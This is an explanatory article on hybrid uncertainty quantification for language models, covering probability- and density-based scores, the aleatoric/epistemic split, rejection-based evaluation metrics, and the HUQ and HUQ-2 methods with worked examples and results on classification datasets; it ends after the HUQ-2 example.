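# Hybrid uncertainty estimation for text generation and hallucination detection

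## What an uncertainty score measures and how it is tested

Uncertainty estimation for text generation assigns an uncertainty score to each output of a language model. The higher the score, the less a reader should trust the output. Hybrid methods compute the score from two or more signals, such as the probability the model assigned to its own words and the distance of its internal states from familiar data. Researchers use the scores mainly to detect hallucinations, which are fluent generated content that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on.

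Suppose someone asks a model when a little-known botanist died, and it answers "1874" when the right year is 1881. The wording doesn't show that the answer is wrong. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) call this a factuality hallucination, because the answer conflicts with real-world facts. Their other class, faithfulness hallucination, covers text that departs from the prompt, the supplied context or its own reasoning. For example, if an obituary mentions no year of death, a summary that adds one is unfaithful even if the year is correct.

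Selective generation means withholding the outputs with the highest uncertainty scores or passing them to a person. A system that gave "1874" a high score would withhold it and send the question to a librarian or, as Fadeeva, Vashurin and colleagues suggest in *LM-Polygraph* (2023), to a more advanced model. The main advantage over automatic fact-checking is that selective generation needs no reference source to check against. However, it depends on the model tending to be more uncertain when it is wrong, and it will let through a falsehood to which the model gives a high probability.

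Current models often answer when they should decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall and measures wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

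### From token probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text as input. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $L$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is therefore a product:

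$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Here $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens already written. If the botanist's year consists of two tokens, "18" with probability 0.95 and "74" with probability 0.20, the answer "1874" has probability 0.19. If the model instead writes "She died in 1874", with probabilities of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 for the first three words and the same probabilities for the digits, the product falls to 0.13, although the claim has not changed. No factor can exceed 1, so extra tokens never raise the product and almost always lower it. At 0.9 per token, a five-token answer has probability 0.59 and a fifty-token answer 0.005.

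The simplest uncertainty scores come from classification, where a model chooses among a fixed set of classes. Softmax response (SR) is one minus the probability of the most likely class $c$:

$$\mathrm{SR}(x) = 1 - \max_c\, p(c \mid x)$$

Entropy uses the whole distribution:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Two predictions can have the same SR but different entropy. A classifier that gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each has an SR of 0.5, and so does one that gives three classes 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.04 in the second, because the remaining probability is spread over two classes instead of one.

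Maximum sequence probability (MSP) carries the idea of SR over to text. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, write it as

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = 1 - P(y \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the text the model produced. Despite the name, then, the score is high when the probability is low. Software often uses $-\ln P(y \mid x)$ instead, which avoids very small numbers and puts the outputs in the same order. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the log-probabilities before it converts them back:

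$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ln P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that every token had probability 1, and larger values mean more uncertainty.

Neither score works well in the botanist example, because both change with the wording while the reader's risk of being misled about the year stays the same. Changing "1874" to "She died in 1874" raises MSP from 0.81 to 0.87 because the sentence is longer. It lowers perplexity from 2.29 to 1.50 because perplexity averages over tokens, and the three added words are easier to predict than the one uncertain pair of digits.

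Entropy is harder to compute for text because the sum would run over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens, and each would need its own run of the model. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) estimates the entropy from a sample of outputs and divides each log-probability by the length of its output so that long and short texts can be compared. Mean token entropy, a substitute that requires less computation, averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over the steps of a single output.

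All of these scores also count variation in wording as uncertainty, for example when a model divides its probability among "1874", "in 1874" and "She died in 1874". Vashurin and colleagues argue that this uncertainty should usually not count when the meaning is the same. Semantic entropy is one attempt to exclude it, by grouping sampled answers by meaning before computing an entropy.

### Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty

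A model's probabilities can spread out for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data or the task itself. For example, annotators may disagree over whether a sarcastic post is toxic, and a request to name a city on the Danube has several good answers. More training data would not remove this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and it is high on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues give the example of a model trained mostly on English that has to handle a language with few written resources. Total uncertainty combines the two.

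Bayesian statistics makes the sum exact. Instead of one fixed set of network parameters $w$, it works with a probability distribution over all the settings that the training data $D$ leave plausible, the posterior $p(w \mid D)$. Averaging the predictions of all these settings yields the posterior predictive distribution, $p(y \mid x, D)$, and its entropy splits into two terms:

$$H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\big[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\big] + I(y; w \mid x, D)$$

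The left side is total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the aleatoric part, which is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew the correct parameters. The last term, the mutual information between the output and the parameters, is the epistemic part, which measures how much the predictions of the plausible models differ.

An example with two models and two classes shows how the terms behave. If both models assign each class a probability of 0.5, the average prediction is the same. Total uncertainty and expected entropy are then both 0.69 and mutual information is zero, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model instead assigns 0.9 and 0.1 while the other assigns 0.1 and 0.9, the average prediction and total uncertainty do not change. But each model is now fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.33. The remaining 0.37 is mutual information,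 which reflects disagreement between the models that more or better data could in principle resolve.

Kang and colleagues also define the split in terms of error. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of a prediction under the true distribution of answers. The aleatoric part is the loss that the best possible predictor would still incur, and the epistemic part is any loss beyond that. If 60% of careful readers would call a post toxic, a perfect classifier still disagrees with 40% of them, which is the aleatoric part. A classifier that chooses "not toxic" disagrees with 60%, and the extra 20 percentage points are the epistemic part. The definition is attractive because it ties uncertainty directly to mistakes, but nobody can compute the two parts from it because the true distribution is unknown.

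The entropy split is also hard to compute in practice. An ordinary language model is a single setting of the parameters, and its softmax output is $p(y \mid x, w)$ for that setting. The full posterior is intractable for neural networks, as Malinin and Gales explain, so researchers approximate it with an ensemble. They either train several networks independently or run one network repeatedly while randomly switching off some of its units, a technique known as Monte Carlo dropout. Both methods require more computation as the number of networks or runs grows. With one model and one run, there is no disagreement to measure, so the mutual information cannot be estimated. The entropy of that model's output can still be computed, but it is only a single draw of the quantity that the aleatoric term averages.

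For this reason the literature on hybrid scores treats SR, entropy and MSP as aleatoric scores, but this is only a loose working convention. A network that has learned little about botanists may spread its probability over dozens of years, which raises MSP for an epistemic reason. Or it may put 0.95 on a wrong year, which keeps the score low even though the gap in what it has learned is just as large. Labels in the literature are also not always consistent with the theory. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), a study of uncertainty estimates under noise, lists as epistemic a score that averages class probabilities over many dropout runs and subtracts the largest average from one. In the Bayesian split, that average stands in for the posterior predictive distribution, so the score reflects total uncertainty.

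Epistemic scores for single models are usually computed from something other than the output probabilities, such as the model's hidden representations. A density-based score rises as the hidden representation of an input moves away from a set of reference representations. The standard example is the Mahalanobis distance (MD), which scales each direction by how much the data vary along it. Such scores are good at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data used to fit the model or the detector. *LM-Polygraph* notes that they miss ambiguity in inputs that closely resemble the reference data. Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification (HUQ) addresses this by combining the ranks of a density-based score and a probability-based one.

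Kang and colleagues hold that epistemic uncertainty is the part of uncertainty most closely tied to hallucination, since a model that must answer where it lacks knowledge is more likely to fabricate. This is reasonable for epistemic uncertainty as the theory defines it, but whether any computable score is also closely tied to hallucination has to be tested. Vashurin and colleagues take the practical view that a probability, an entropy or a distance can each serve as a measure of uncertainty if it helps solve the task at hand.

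### Testing a score by rejecting answers

To test an uncertainty score, researchers collect a model's answers to a set of questions and grade each answer, either as right or wrong or with a number for quality. They then check whether the answers with high uncertainty scores are the ones with poor grades. Three measures are the most common in the literature, and a small example is enough to compute all of them.

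For example, a method might give five answers, A to E, uncertainty scores of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80. Answers A, B and D are right, and C and E are wrong. The scores separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, except that C, which is wrong, has a lower uncertainty score than D, which is right.

ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1. The example has two wrong answers and three right ones, which make six pairs. E scores higher than all three right answers and C scores higher than two of them, so ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

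The area under the risk-coverage curve (AUC-RC) follows what happens as a system answers more and more of the questions, beginning with those it is least uncertain about. Coverage is the share of answers the system keeps, and risk is the error rate among the kept answers. With $r_k$ as the error rate among the $k$ least uncertain of $n$ answers,

$$\text{AUC-RC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

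and lower is better. For the five answers the successive error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their mean is 0.197. A perfect ordering would reach 0.13, while random ordering would average 0.40, the model's overall error rate. An AUC-RC value is hard to interpret without those two reference points. A model that errs on 2% of questions gets an area of about 0.02 even from random scores, which looks excellent and reveals nothing about the score.

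The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) builds the reference points in. It starts from all the answers, rejects the most uncertain first and tracks the average quality of what remains. It then divides the area gained over random rejection by the area that perfect rejection would gain:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $A$ is the area under a curve of average quality against the share of answers rejected. Random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. The curves for the five answers are below, with quality measured as the share of kept answers that are right.

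| Answers rejected | Answers kept by the score | Quality, by the score | Quality, random | Quality, perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | A, B | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 4 | A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The random column stays at 0.60 because discarding answers at random does not change the expected share that is right. Subtracting it from the score's column leaves gains of 0, 0.15, 0.07, 0.40 and 0.40, which add up to 1.02. The perfect column gains 0, 0.15, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, or 1.35 in total. Every step has the same width, so the widths cancel, and PRR is 1.02 divided by 1.35, about 0.75. The score loses a quarter of the possible gain because it puts one pair of answers in the wrong order. Software may draw the curve slightly differently between the points, or stop at a maximum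 share of rejections, which changes PRR slightly.

When grades are either right or wrong, PRR is a rescaled AUC-RC, and (0.40 − 0.197) / (0.40 − 0.13) again gives 0.75. ROC-AUC weighs errors differently. Suppose the wrong answer C had received the lowest uncertainty score of the five, with the order of the others unchanged. ROC-AUC would fall to 0.5, the value expected from a random ranking. PRR would fall to −0.36, which is worse than random, because the most trusted answer stays in the kept set at every step and makes up a larger share of it as the set shrinks. PRR therefore heavily penalises confident errors, which harm a system that keeps only its surest answers.

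PRR also has the advantage of accepting graded quality, whereas ROC-AUC needs each output to be marked right or wrong. *LM-Polygraph* grades outputs by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text, and by BERTScore, which compares the two texts through a neural network's representations of their words. Its results show that the better choice between MSP and perplexity can depend on the task. For one of the two seven-billion-parameter models in the study, with ROUGE-L as the grade, MSP reached a PRR of 0.35 on the conversational question set CoQA, while perplexity reached only 0.11. On German-to-English translation, MSP reached 0.32 and perplexity 0.41. Length may explain the difference, because reference answers in CoQA are short, so a rambling output tends to get both a poor grade and a high MSP score, while the length of a translation depends mostly on the source sentence.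 On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, MSP reached 0.01, which is almost no better than discarding summaries at random.

These models date from 2023 and are small by present standards, so the exact values matter less than how widely they vary. The same formula on the same model was useful for one task and worthless for another. Grading by word overlap also adds noise, because a correct answer in unusual words can score low. A low PRR may therefore reflect poor grading as much as a poor uncertainty score.

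All three measures depend only on how the uncertainty scores rank the answers. Doubling every score does not change them, so an operator cannot tell from a PRR of 0.75 where to set the threshold, or how likely an answer with a score of 0.30 is to be wrong. To convert scores into confidence values, Vashurin and colleagues fit a separate function on held-out examples. The simplest version sorts those examples into bins by uncertainty and uses the average quality in the matching bin as the confidence of a new answer.

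### From classification to text generation, 2023 to 2026

HUQ began as a method for classification. Artem Vazhentsev and colleagues introduced it in 2023, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Toronto, for ambiguous tasks such as the detection of toxic posts. The steps from there to text generation overlap in time:

- **2023.** At the same meeting Vazhentsev and another group of co-authors applied density-based scores to translation and other sequence-to-sequence models, to detect OOD inputs. Later that year *LM-Polygraph* put HUQ into a software library for text generation, next to MSP, perplexity and semantic entropy.
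- **2024.** Vashurin and colleagues extended the library into a benchmark of eleven tasks. In *Unconditional Truthfulness*, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained a model to capture how the uncertainty of one token depends on the tokens before it.
- **2025.** In February Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025), proposed a revised hybrid, HUQ-2, again for classification. A further paper by Vazhentsev and colleagues computed density-based scores token by token for large language models. In May *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) drew its signal from attention heads, the components through which a model relates each token to earlier ones.
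- **2026.** Vazhentsev's dissertation, *Оценка неопределенности в задачах обработки естественного языка*, whose title means "Uncertainty estimation in natural language processing tasks", gathered much of this work in one place.

The dissertation presents HUQ and its medical revision in the chapter on text classification. Its chapter on large language models develops two other methods, which both learn from examples. One uses density-based scores from the model's layers as features, and the other models the dependence between tokens through attention.

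## The hybrid method: ranking and combining two kinds of uncertainty

In *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) designed the 2023 version of HUQ for text classification jobs such as content moderation, where a system can pass doubtful posts to human moderators. They argue that classifiers make mistakes mainly on texts unlike the training data and on familiar ones that could reasonably have more than one label, so HUQ combines an epistemic and an aleatoric score into one ranking. The aleatoric score is SR or entropy, and the choice made little difference in the experiments. For the epistemic score, they tried three density-based scores from earlier work.

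### Three ways to measure unfamiliarity

Before a classifier assigns a label, it converts the text into a list of numbers called the hidden representation. In BERT, a language model from 2018, the list has 768 numbers, so each text is a point in 768-dimensional space. Training tends to gather texts with the same label into a cluster, and the density-based scores use these clusters as their reference.

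The Mahalanobis distance (MD) takes the shape of the clusters into account. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936, for comparing measurements of skulls. For a text $x$ with hidden representation $h(x)$, the HUQ study computes

$$U_E^{\mathrm{MD}}(x) = \min_{c}\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average representation of the training texts with label $c$. The shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the representations in all classes vary around their class averages in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse scales each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction, and the minimum keeps only the distance to the nearest class. The formula gives the squared distance, which ranks the texts in the same order as the distance itself.

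Suppose each representation had only two numbers. Neutral posts centre on the point (0, 0) and toxic posts on (10, 0). In both classes the horizontal variance is 4, the vertical variance is 1 and the two numbers vary independently. Posts at (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally far from the neutral centre in Euclidean distance, but their squared MDs are 4 and 16. The vertical deviation counts for more because posts vary less in that direction.

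Lee et al. (2018) applied MD to image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They point out that if every class forms a Gaussian cluster with the same covariance, the class probabilities have the same form as a softmax classifier's output. In the example, if both classes are equally common, the probability of a class is proportional to $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d^2$ is the squared distance to its centre. This makes it possible to compute SR and MD for the same points.

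| Post | Position | Squared MD | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical neutral post | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.000004 |
| Borderline post | (5, 0) | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar post | (0, 8) | 64 | 0.000004 |
| Unfamiliar borderline post | (5, 8) | 70.25 | 0.5 |

Moving a post up by 8 units adds 64 to its squared distance from both centres. The softmax depends only on the difference between the two distances, so the classifier is as confident about the post at (0, 8) as about the most typical neutral post. MD has the opposite weakness. The borderline post at (5, 0), which could belong to either class, gets a value of 6.25, while a plainly neutral post at (−6, 0) gets a higher value of 9.

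Lee and colleagues tested MD on a network trained to classify small photographs, with images of house numbers as the OOD data. The network's highest class probability separated the two sets with a ROC-AUC of 0.899, and MD reached 0.939. Slightly altering each input and using a weighted combination of distances from several layers raised this to 0.991. HUQ uses MD without these two changes, on a single layer, usually the last one before the output.

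Robust density estimation (RDE) addresses the difficulty of estimating MD's covariance matrix in 768 dimensions. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that BERT's representations hardly vary in some directions, with variances of about $10^{-12}$. MD divides each squared deviation by the variance, so a deviation of 0.001 in such a direction adds a million to the squared distance. Unusual training texts also pull the class averages towards themselves and distort the covariance.

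RDE first compresses the representations with kernel principal component analysis, which keeps the directions that explain most of the variation and can capture curved patterns. It then looks for the subset of training texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, in effect the most compact one, and estimates the centre and covariance from those texts alone. Each class has its own covariance matrix. Yoo and colleagues developed RDE to detect adversarial examples, texts in which an attacker has swapped words to change the classifier's label without a human reader noticing anything odd. RDE had the best ROC-AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model.

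Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian distribution to each class and adds up their densities, weighting each class by its share of the training data. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, introduced it for images. A high density means that the input is familiar, so an uncertainty score has to reverse the sign:

$$U_E^{\mathrm{DDU}}(x) = -\ln \sum_{c} p\big(h(x)\mid y=c\big)\,p(y=c)$$

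The HUQ paper prints the density itself as the uncertainty score, which would rank the most familiar texts as the most uncertain. The software library *probly* (2026) uses the negative log-likelihood, as above. The mistake is probably only in the HUQ paper's printed formula, because DDU did better than SR on several datasets, which would be very unlikely if the experiments had used the wrong sign.

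All three scores also depend on the network representing unfamiliar texts differently from familiar ones. Sometimes it maps both to the same region, a failure known as feature collapse, and then no measure of distance can distinguish them. Mukhoti and colleagues reduce this risk with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch the distances between its inputs. The HUQ study applied it to only one layer, near the output.

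### What each score misses

Vazhentsev and colleagues illustrate the problem with two moons, a toy dataset of 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They coloured the plane according to each uncertainty score. MD and RDE are high in the empty space far from the data but low in the gap between the crescents, where a small shift would change the label. SR and entropy are high in that gap but low in much of the empty space. HUQ is high in both regions. The figure explains the idea well, but a flat plane with two tidy classes is much easier to cover than the representations of real texts.

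Mukhoti and colleagues found the same pattern with images. They trained networks on handwritten digits, including many ambiguous ones that could be read as two different numbers, and used pictures of clothing as OOD data. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones but was unpredictable for clothing. Networks trained on the same digits could give the same unfamiliar picture low or high entropy. Density separated clothing from digits, provided the network had a well-regularised representation, but it did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones.

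They keep both scores and use them in turn. If the density is low, the input is unfamiliar and the prediction should not be trusted. If the density is high, the entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous. This helps with diagnosis, but a moderation team with time to review 500 posts needs a single ranked list, and the two-step procedure doesn't determine whether a rather unfamiliar post should come before a very ambiguous one. The default version of DDU in *probly* doesn't determine this either, since it has no score for total uncertainty and uses softmax entropy alone for selective prediction.

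Vazhentsev and colleagues also object to using density alone for every input outside the familiar region. Many of those inputs are only somewhat far from the training data, and the classifier's probabilities may still be informative for them.

### From two scores to one ordering

The two scores have very different scales. With two classes, SR runs from 0 to 0.5, while a squared MD in 768 dimensions can easily reach the hundreds, so their sum would rank texts almost entirely by MD. HUQ avoids this by replacing each score with its rank in a reference dataset $D$. The rank $R(u, D)$ is the position of the score $u$ when the scores in $D$ are sorted from lowest to highest. With 100 reference cases, a rank of 96 means 95 of them have lower scores. A system that receives texts one at a time can store the sorted reference scores and look up where each new score falls.

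*Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification improved classification accuracy for ambiguous texts*, an account for general readers by Vazhentsev and Khamadeev, contrasts ranking with earlier methods that added raw scores or switched between them at a threshold. Ranking discards the size of the differences between scores. Texts with neighbouring ranks may have nearly equal distances, or distances of 50 and 5,000. But selective classification depends only on the order of the texts, and ranks preserve that order exactly within each score.

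HUQ then sorts texts into three groups with two thresholds. A text is in-distribution if its epistemic score is at most $\delta_{\min}$. An in-distribution text counts as ambiguous if its aleatoric score is above $\delta_{\max}$. With $D_{\mathrm{ID}}$ as the in-distribution part of the reference data, the final score is

$$U_{\mathrm{HUQ}}(x) = \begin{cases} R\big(U_A(x), D_{\mathrm{ID}}\big) & \text{in-distribution and clear} \\[4pt] R\big(U_A(x), D\big) & \text{in-distribution and ambiguous} \\[4pt] (1-\alpha)\,R\big(U_E(x), D\big) + \alpha\,R\big(U_A(x), D\big) & \text{not in-distribution} \end{cases}$$

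Vazhentsev and colleagues trust clear in-distribution texts most, so HUQ ranks them only against other in-distribution texts, which keeps their scores low. They consider ambiguous in-distribution texts the most prone to error, and HUQ gives these their aleatoric rank among all the reference texts. For all other texts, HUQ takes a weighted average of the aleatoric and epistemic ranks. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives the aleatoric rank more influence.

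In this example, the reference dataset has 100 cases, of which 15 are in-distribution, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The table shows the scores of three new texts.

| Text | Epistemic rank | Aleatoric rank | Calculation | HUQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 8 | 40 (6th among the 15) | rank among the 15 | 6 |
| Ambiguous and familiar | 10 | 96 | rank among all 100 | 96 |
| Unfamiliar and ambiguous | 90 | 90 | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 | 90 |

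The clear text drops from rank 40 to 6 because HUQ compares it only with the other familiar cases. This is intended, but it creates jumps at the thresholds. If the text had an epistemic rank of 16 instead of 8, it would fall just outside the in-distribution group and score 28. The jump at $\delta_{\max}$ can be much larger. If that threshold lies between aleatoric ranks 90 and 91, a familiar text at rank 91 scores 91, while one at rank 90 might come 14th among the 15 familiar texts and score 14, even though the classifier is almost equally unsure about both.

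The last row shows a different problem. The third text is near the top of both lists, yet it scores lower than the familiar text, whose only problem is ambiguity. An average can never exceed the larger of the two ranks, so HUQ's fixed average gives no extra weight to a text for being uncertain on both counts, even if that combination is especially likely to lead to an error. A team using HUQ to choose one of the three texts for review would choose the familiar one. Whether this is the better choice depends on how often each kind of text leads to an error.

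To set the thresholds and the weight, Vazhentsev and colleagues held out 20% of the training set as validation data and chose the combination with the lowest AUC-RC. They tried five values of $\delta_{\min}$, which classed between 0% and 20% of the training texts as in-distribution. Three values of $\delta_{\max}$ marked the top 10%, the top 5% or none of the aleatoric scores as ambiguous, and $\alpha$ ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. That makes 165 combinations, which the search repeated for each trained network. (The paper prints these thresholds with a percent sign after the fraction, so "0.05%" there means 5%.)

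These limits make "in-distribution" unusually narrow. At least 80% of the training texts fall outside the group, so HUQ scores most ordinary inputs with the weighted average. The charts in the paper's appendix show that the selected $\delta_{\min}$ was zero for three of the eight datasets, so HUQ in effect only averaged ranks there. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that $\alpha$ affected the results more than either threshold. The search uses labelled examples from the same source as the training data, so it cannot adjust $\alpha$ to a change that happens only after deployment.

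### Results on eight classification datasets

The experiments used BERT and ELECTRA, a similar pretrained network, each with 110 million parameters. Five of the eight datasets concern toxic or hateful language: ParaDetox, ToxiGen, Jigsaw, Twitter and ImplicitHate. The other three are 20 News Groups, which has twenty discussion topics, and SST-5 and Amazon, which contain reviews with five grades from very negative to very positive. Difficulty varied widely, with ELECTRA classifying about 97% of ParaDetox correctly but only 59% of SST-5. For the Twitter test set, Vazhentsev and colleagues chose tweets on which the annotators had disagreed. They trained each network five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

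The table compares the AUC-RC of HUQ, using MD and SR as inputs, with that of the better of those two scores used alone. Lower values are better. The study sums the errors over all coverage levels instead of averaging them, so the values grow with the size of the test set and are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Better input, ELECTRA | HUQ, ELECTRA | Change | Better input, BERT | HUQ, BERT | Change |
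|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 11.8 | 11.3 | −4.7% | 10.4 | 9.7 | −6.5% |
| ToxiGen | 66.2 | 63.7 | −3.8% | 74.5 | 74.3 | −0.2% |
| Jigsaw | 101.0 | 95.1 | −5.9% | 72.9 | 70.5 | −3.2% |
| Twitter | 887.1 | 878.3 | −1.0% | 896.7 | 896.3 | −0.05% |
| ImplicitHate | 380.2 | 386.0 | +1.5% | 426.3 | 416.2 | −2.4% |
| 20 News Groups | 433.4 | 383.2 | −11.6% | 322.7 | 302.4 | −6.3% |
| SST-5 | 446.1 | 433.8 | −2.8% | 460.7 | 464.6 | +0.9% |
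| Amazon | 3529.3 | 3550.7 | +0.6% | 4050.2 | 4051.2 | +0.02% |

HUQ had the lower average on six of the eight datasets with both ELECTRA and BERT. The paper reports slightly larger gains, such as 13.0% instead of 11.6% for 20 News Groups, because it divides the difference by HUQ's own score. It also calls the improvements significant, which seems too strong for several of them. Of the twelve gains, only those of ELECTRA on 20 News Groups and SST-5 are larger than the spread across the five seeds. With BERT on Twitter, HUQ improved the average by 0.4, while its own results varied by about 23. The spread makes the evidence look somewhat weaker than it is, because all the scores come from the same five networks and a bad network worsens all of them. Comparing the scores network by network would be a fairer test.

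The results with the other epistemic scores are similar. With DDU, HUQ did better than both of its inputs on all eight datasets for ELECTRA and on five for BERT. With RDE, it did so on four for ELECTRA and six for BERT. Overall, HUQ had the lowest average in 35 of 48 comparisons. The largest gain came with RDE and ELECTRA on 20 News Groups, where the AUC-RC fell by 15%. RDE was often the hardest score to improve on. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute this to its separate covariance matrix for each class, which lets it follow the boundaries between classes more closely.

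Comparing HUQ with the better of its inputs is also a strict test, because nobody knows in advance which input will be better. For BERT on Jigsaw, DDU had an AUC-RC of 224, SR had 73, and HUQ, which combined them, had 74 (lower is better). HUQ did slightly worse than SR but avoided nearly all the damage from DDU's poor epistemic score. This protection may matter more in practice than the gains of a few percent. However, HUQ brought little improvement on datasets where the test texts differed most from the training texts.

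To test the effect of the mixture, Vazhentsev and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on ToxiGen while keeping the thresholds fixed. With $\alpha$ near 0, HUQ behaved much like MD, which was slightly worse than SR in this run. With $\alpha$ at 1, HUQ used only SR ranks, but the division into groups still made it slightly better than SR alone. The search on validation data had selected 0.5, which was close to the best value on the test set. At 0.5, HUQ's AUC-RC was about 10% lower than MD's and 9% lower than SR's. These gains are more than twice the average for ToxiGen in the table, so the chart probably shows one of the more favourable networks. On seven of the eight datasets, some mixture of the two ranks was better than either extreme.

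Individual examples show where the gains come from. ELECTRA correctly labelled the ParaDetox sentence "He was really scared" as neutral. The sentence's MD was higher than that of 62% of the test texts, but its SR was higher than that of only 1%, and combining the two lowered the 62% to 25%. HUQ cannot help when both inputs are wrong in the same direction. For example, it gave a fairly high uncertainty score to a correctly classified ToxiGen sentence about taxpayers because MD and SR were both high.

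In one Jigsaw example, ELECTRA classified a crude personal insult as toxic, while the dataset labels it neutral. HUQ gave the text a very high uncertainty score, and the paper counts this as successfully detecting an error. But most readers would also call the insult toxic, so the dataset's label seems wrong. An uncertainty score does better on AUC-RC when it predicts disagreement with the labels, and in ambiguous tasks some of that disagreement comes from poor annotation.

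The study also compared HUQ with deep ensembles of five networks. Variants of HUQ were usually the best or second-best method after the ensemble, and they outperformed the ensemble on ParaDetox, 20 News Groups and SST-5. On ImplicitHate and Amazon, only the ensemble clearly improved on SR. SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output that learns when to abstain, did worse than SR on all three datasets where Vazhentsev and colleagues tried it.

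The main argument against the ensemble is the computation and storage it needs. Running five networks instead of one adds about 400% to the computing time for each text, and someone has to train and store all five. HUQ adds far less computing time. The paper gives its overhead as less than 5%. The paper's timings support this for four datasets, but the figure is between 5% and 8% for three others and about 19% for 20 News Groups, where the run took 22.1 seconds instead of 18.6, possibly because MD has to compare each text with twenty class centres. Nearly all of the extra time goes into computing MD, since the ranking and mixing add only 0.02%.

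### HUQ-2 and medical texts

*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* replaces the three cases with a single formula. With $R_E$ and $R_A$ as the epistemic and aleatoric ranks among $N$ reference cases,

$$U_{\mathrm{HUQ\text{-}2}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,R_E^2\left(1-\frac{R_A}{cN}\right) + \alpha\,R_A^2\left(1-\frac{R_E}{cN}\right)$$

Squaring makes high ranks count for more, so a text near the top of one list keeps a high score even if it is low on the other. The terms in brackets reduce each squared rank according to the other rank. A larger constant $c$ makes this reduction smaller. The formula has no thresholds, so the score no longer jumps when a text moves from one group to another.

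The scores below come from applying the formula to the three texts from the earlier example, with $\alpha$ still at 0.5. They are no longer on the scale of ranks, and only their order matters.

| Text | Epistemic rank | Aleatoric rank | HUQ | HUQ-2, $c=3$ | HUQ-2, $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 8 | 40 | 6 | 806 | 755 |
| Ambiguous and familiar | 10 | 96 | 96 | 4488 | 4149 |
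| Unfamiliar and ambiguous | 90 | 90 | 90 | 5670 | 810 |

With $c=3$, the text with high uncertainty of both kinds moves ahead of the ambiguous but familiar text. Its squared ranks are both 8,100, and the reduction leaves 70% of each, so their average is 5,670. The familiar text gets almost all of its score from the aleatoric term, because its squared epistemic rank is only 100.

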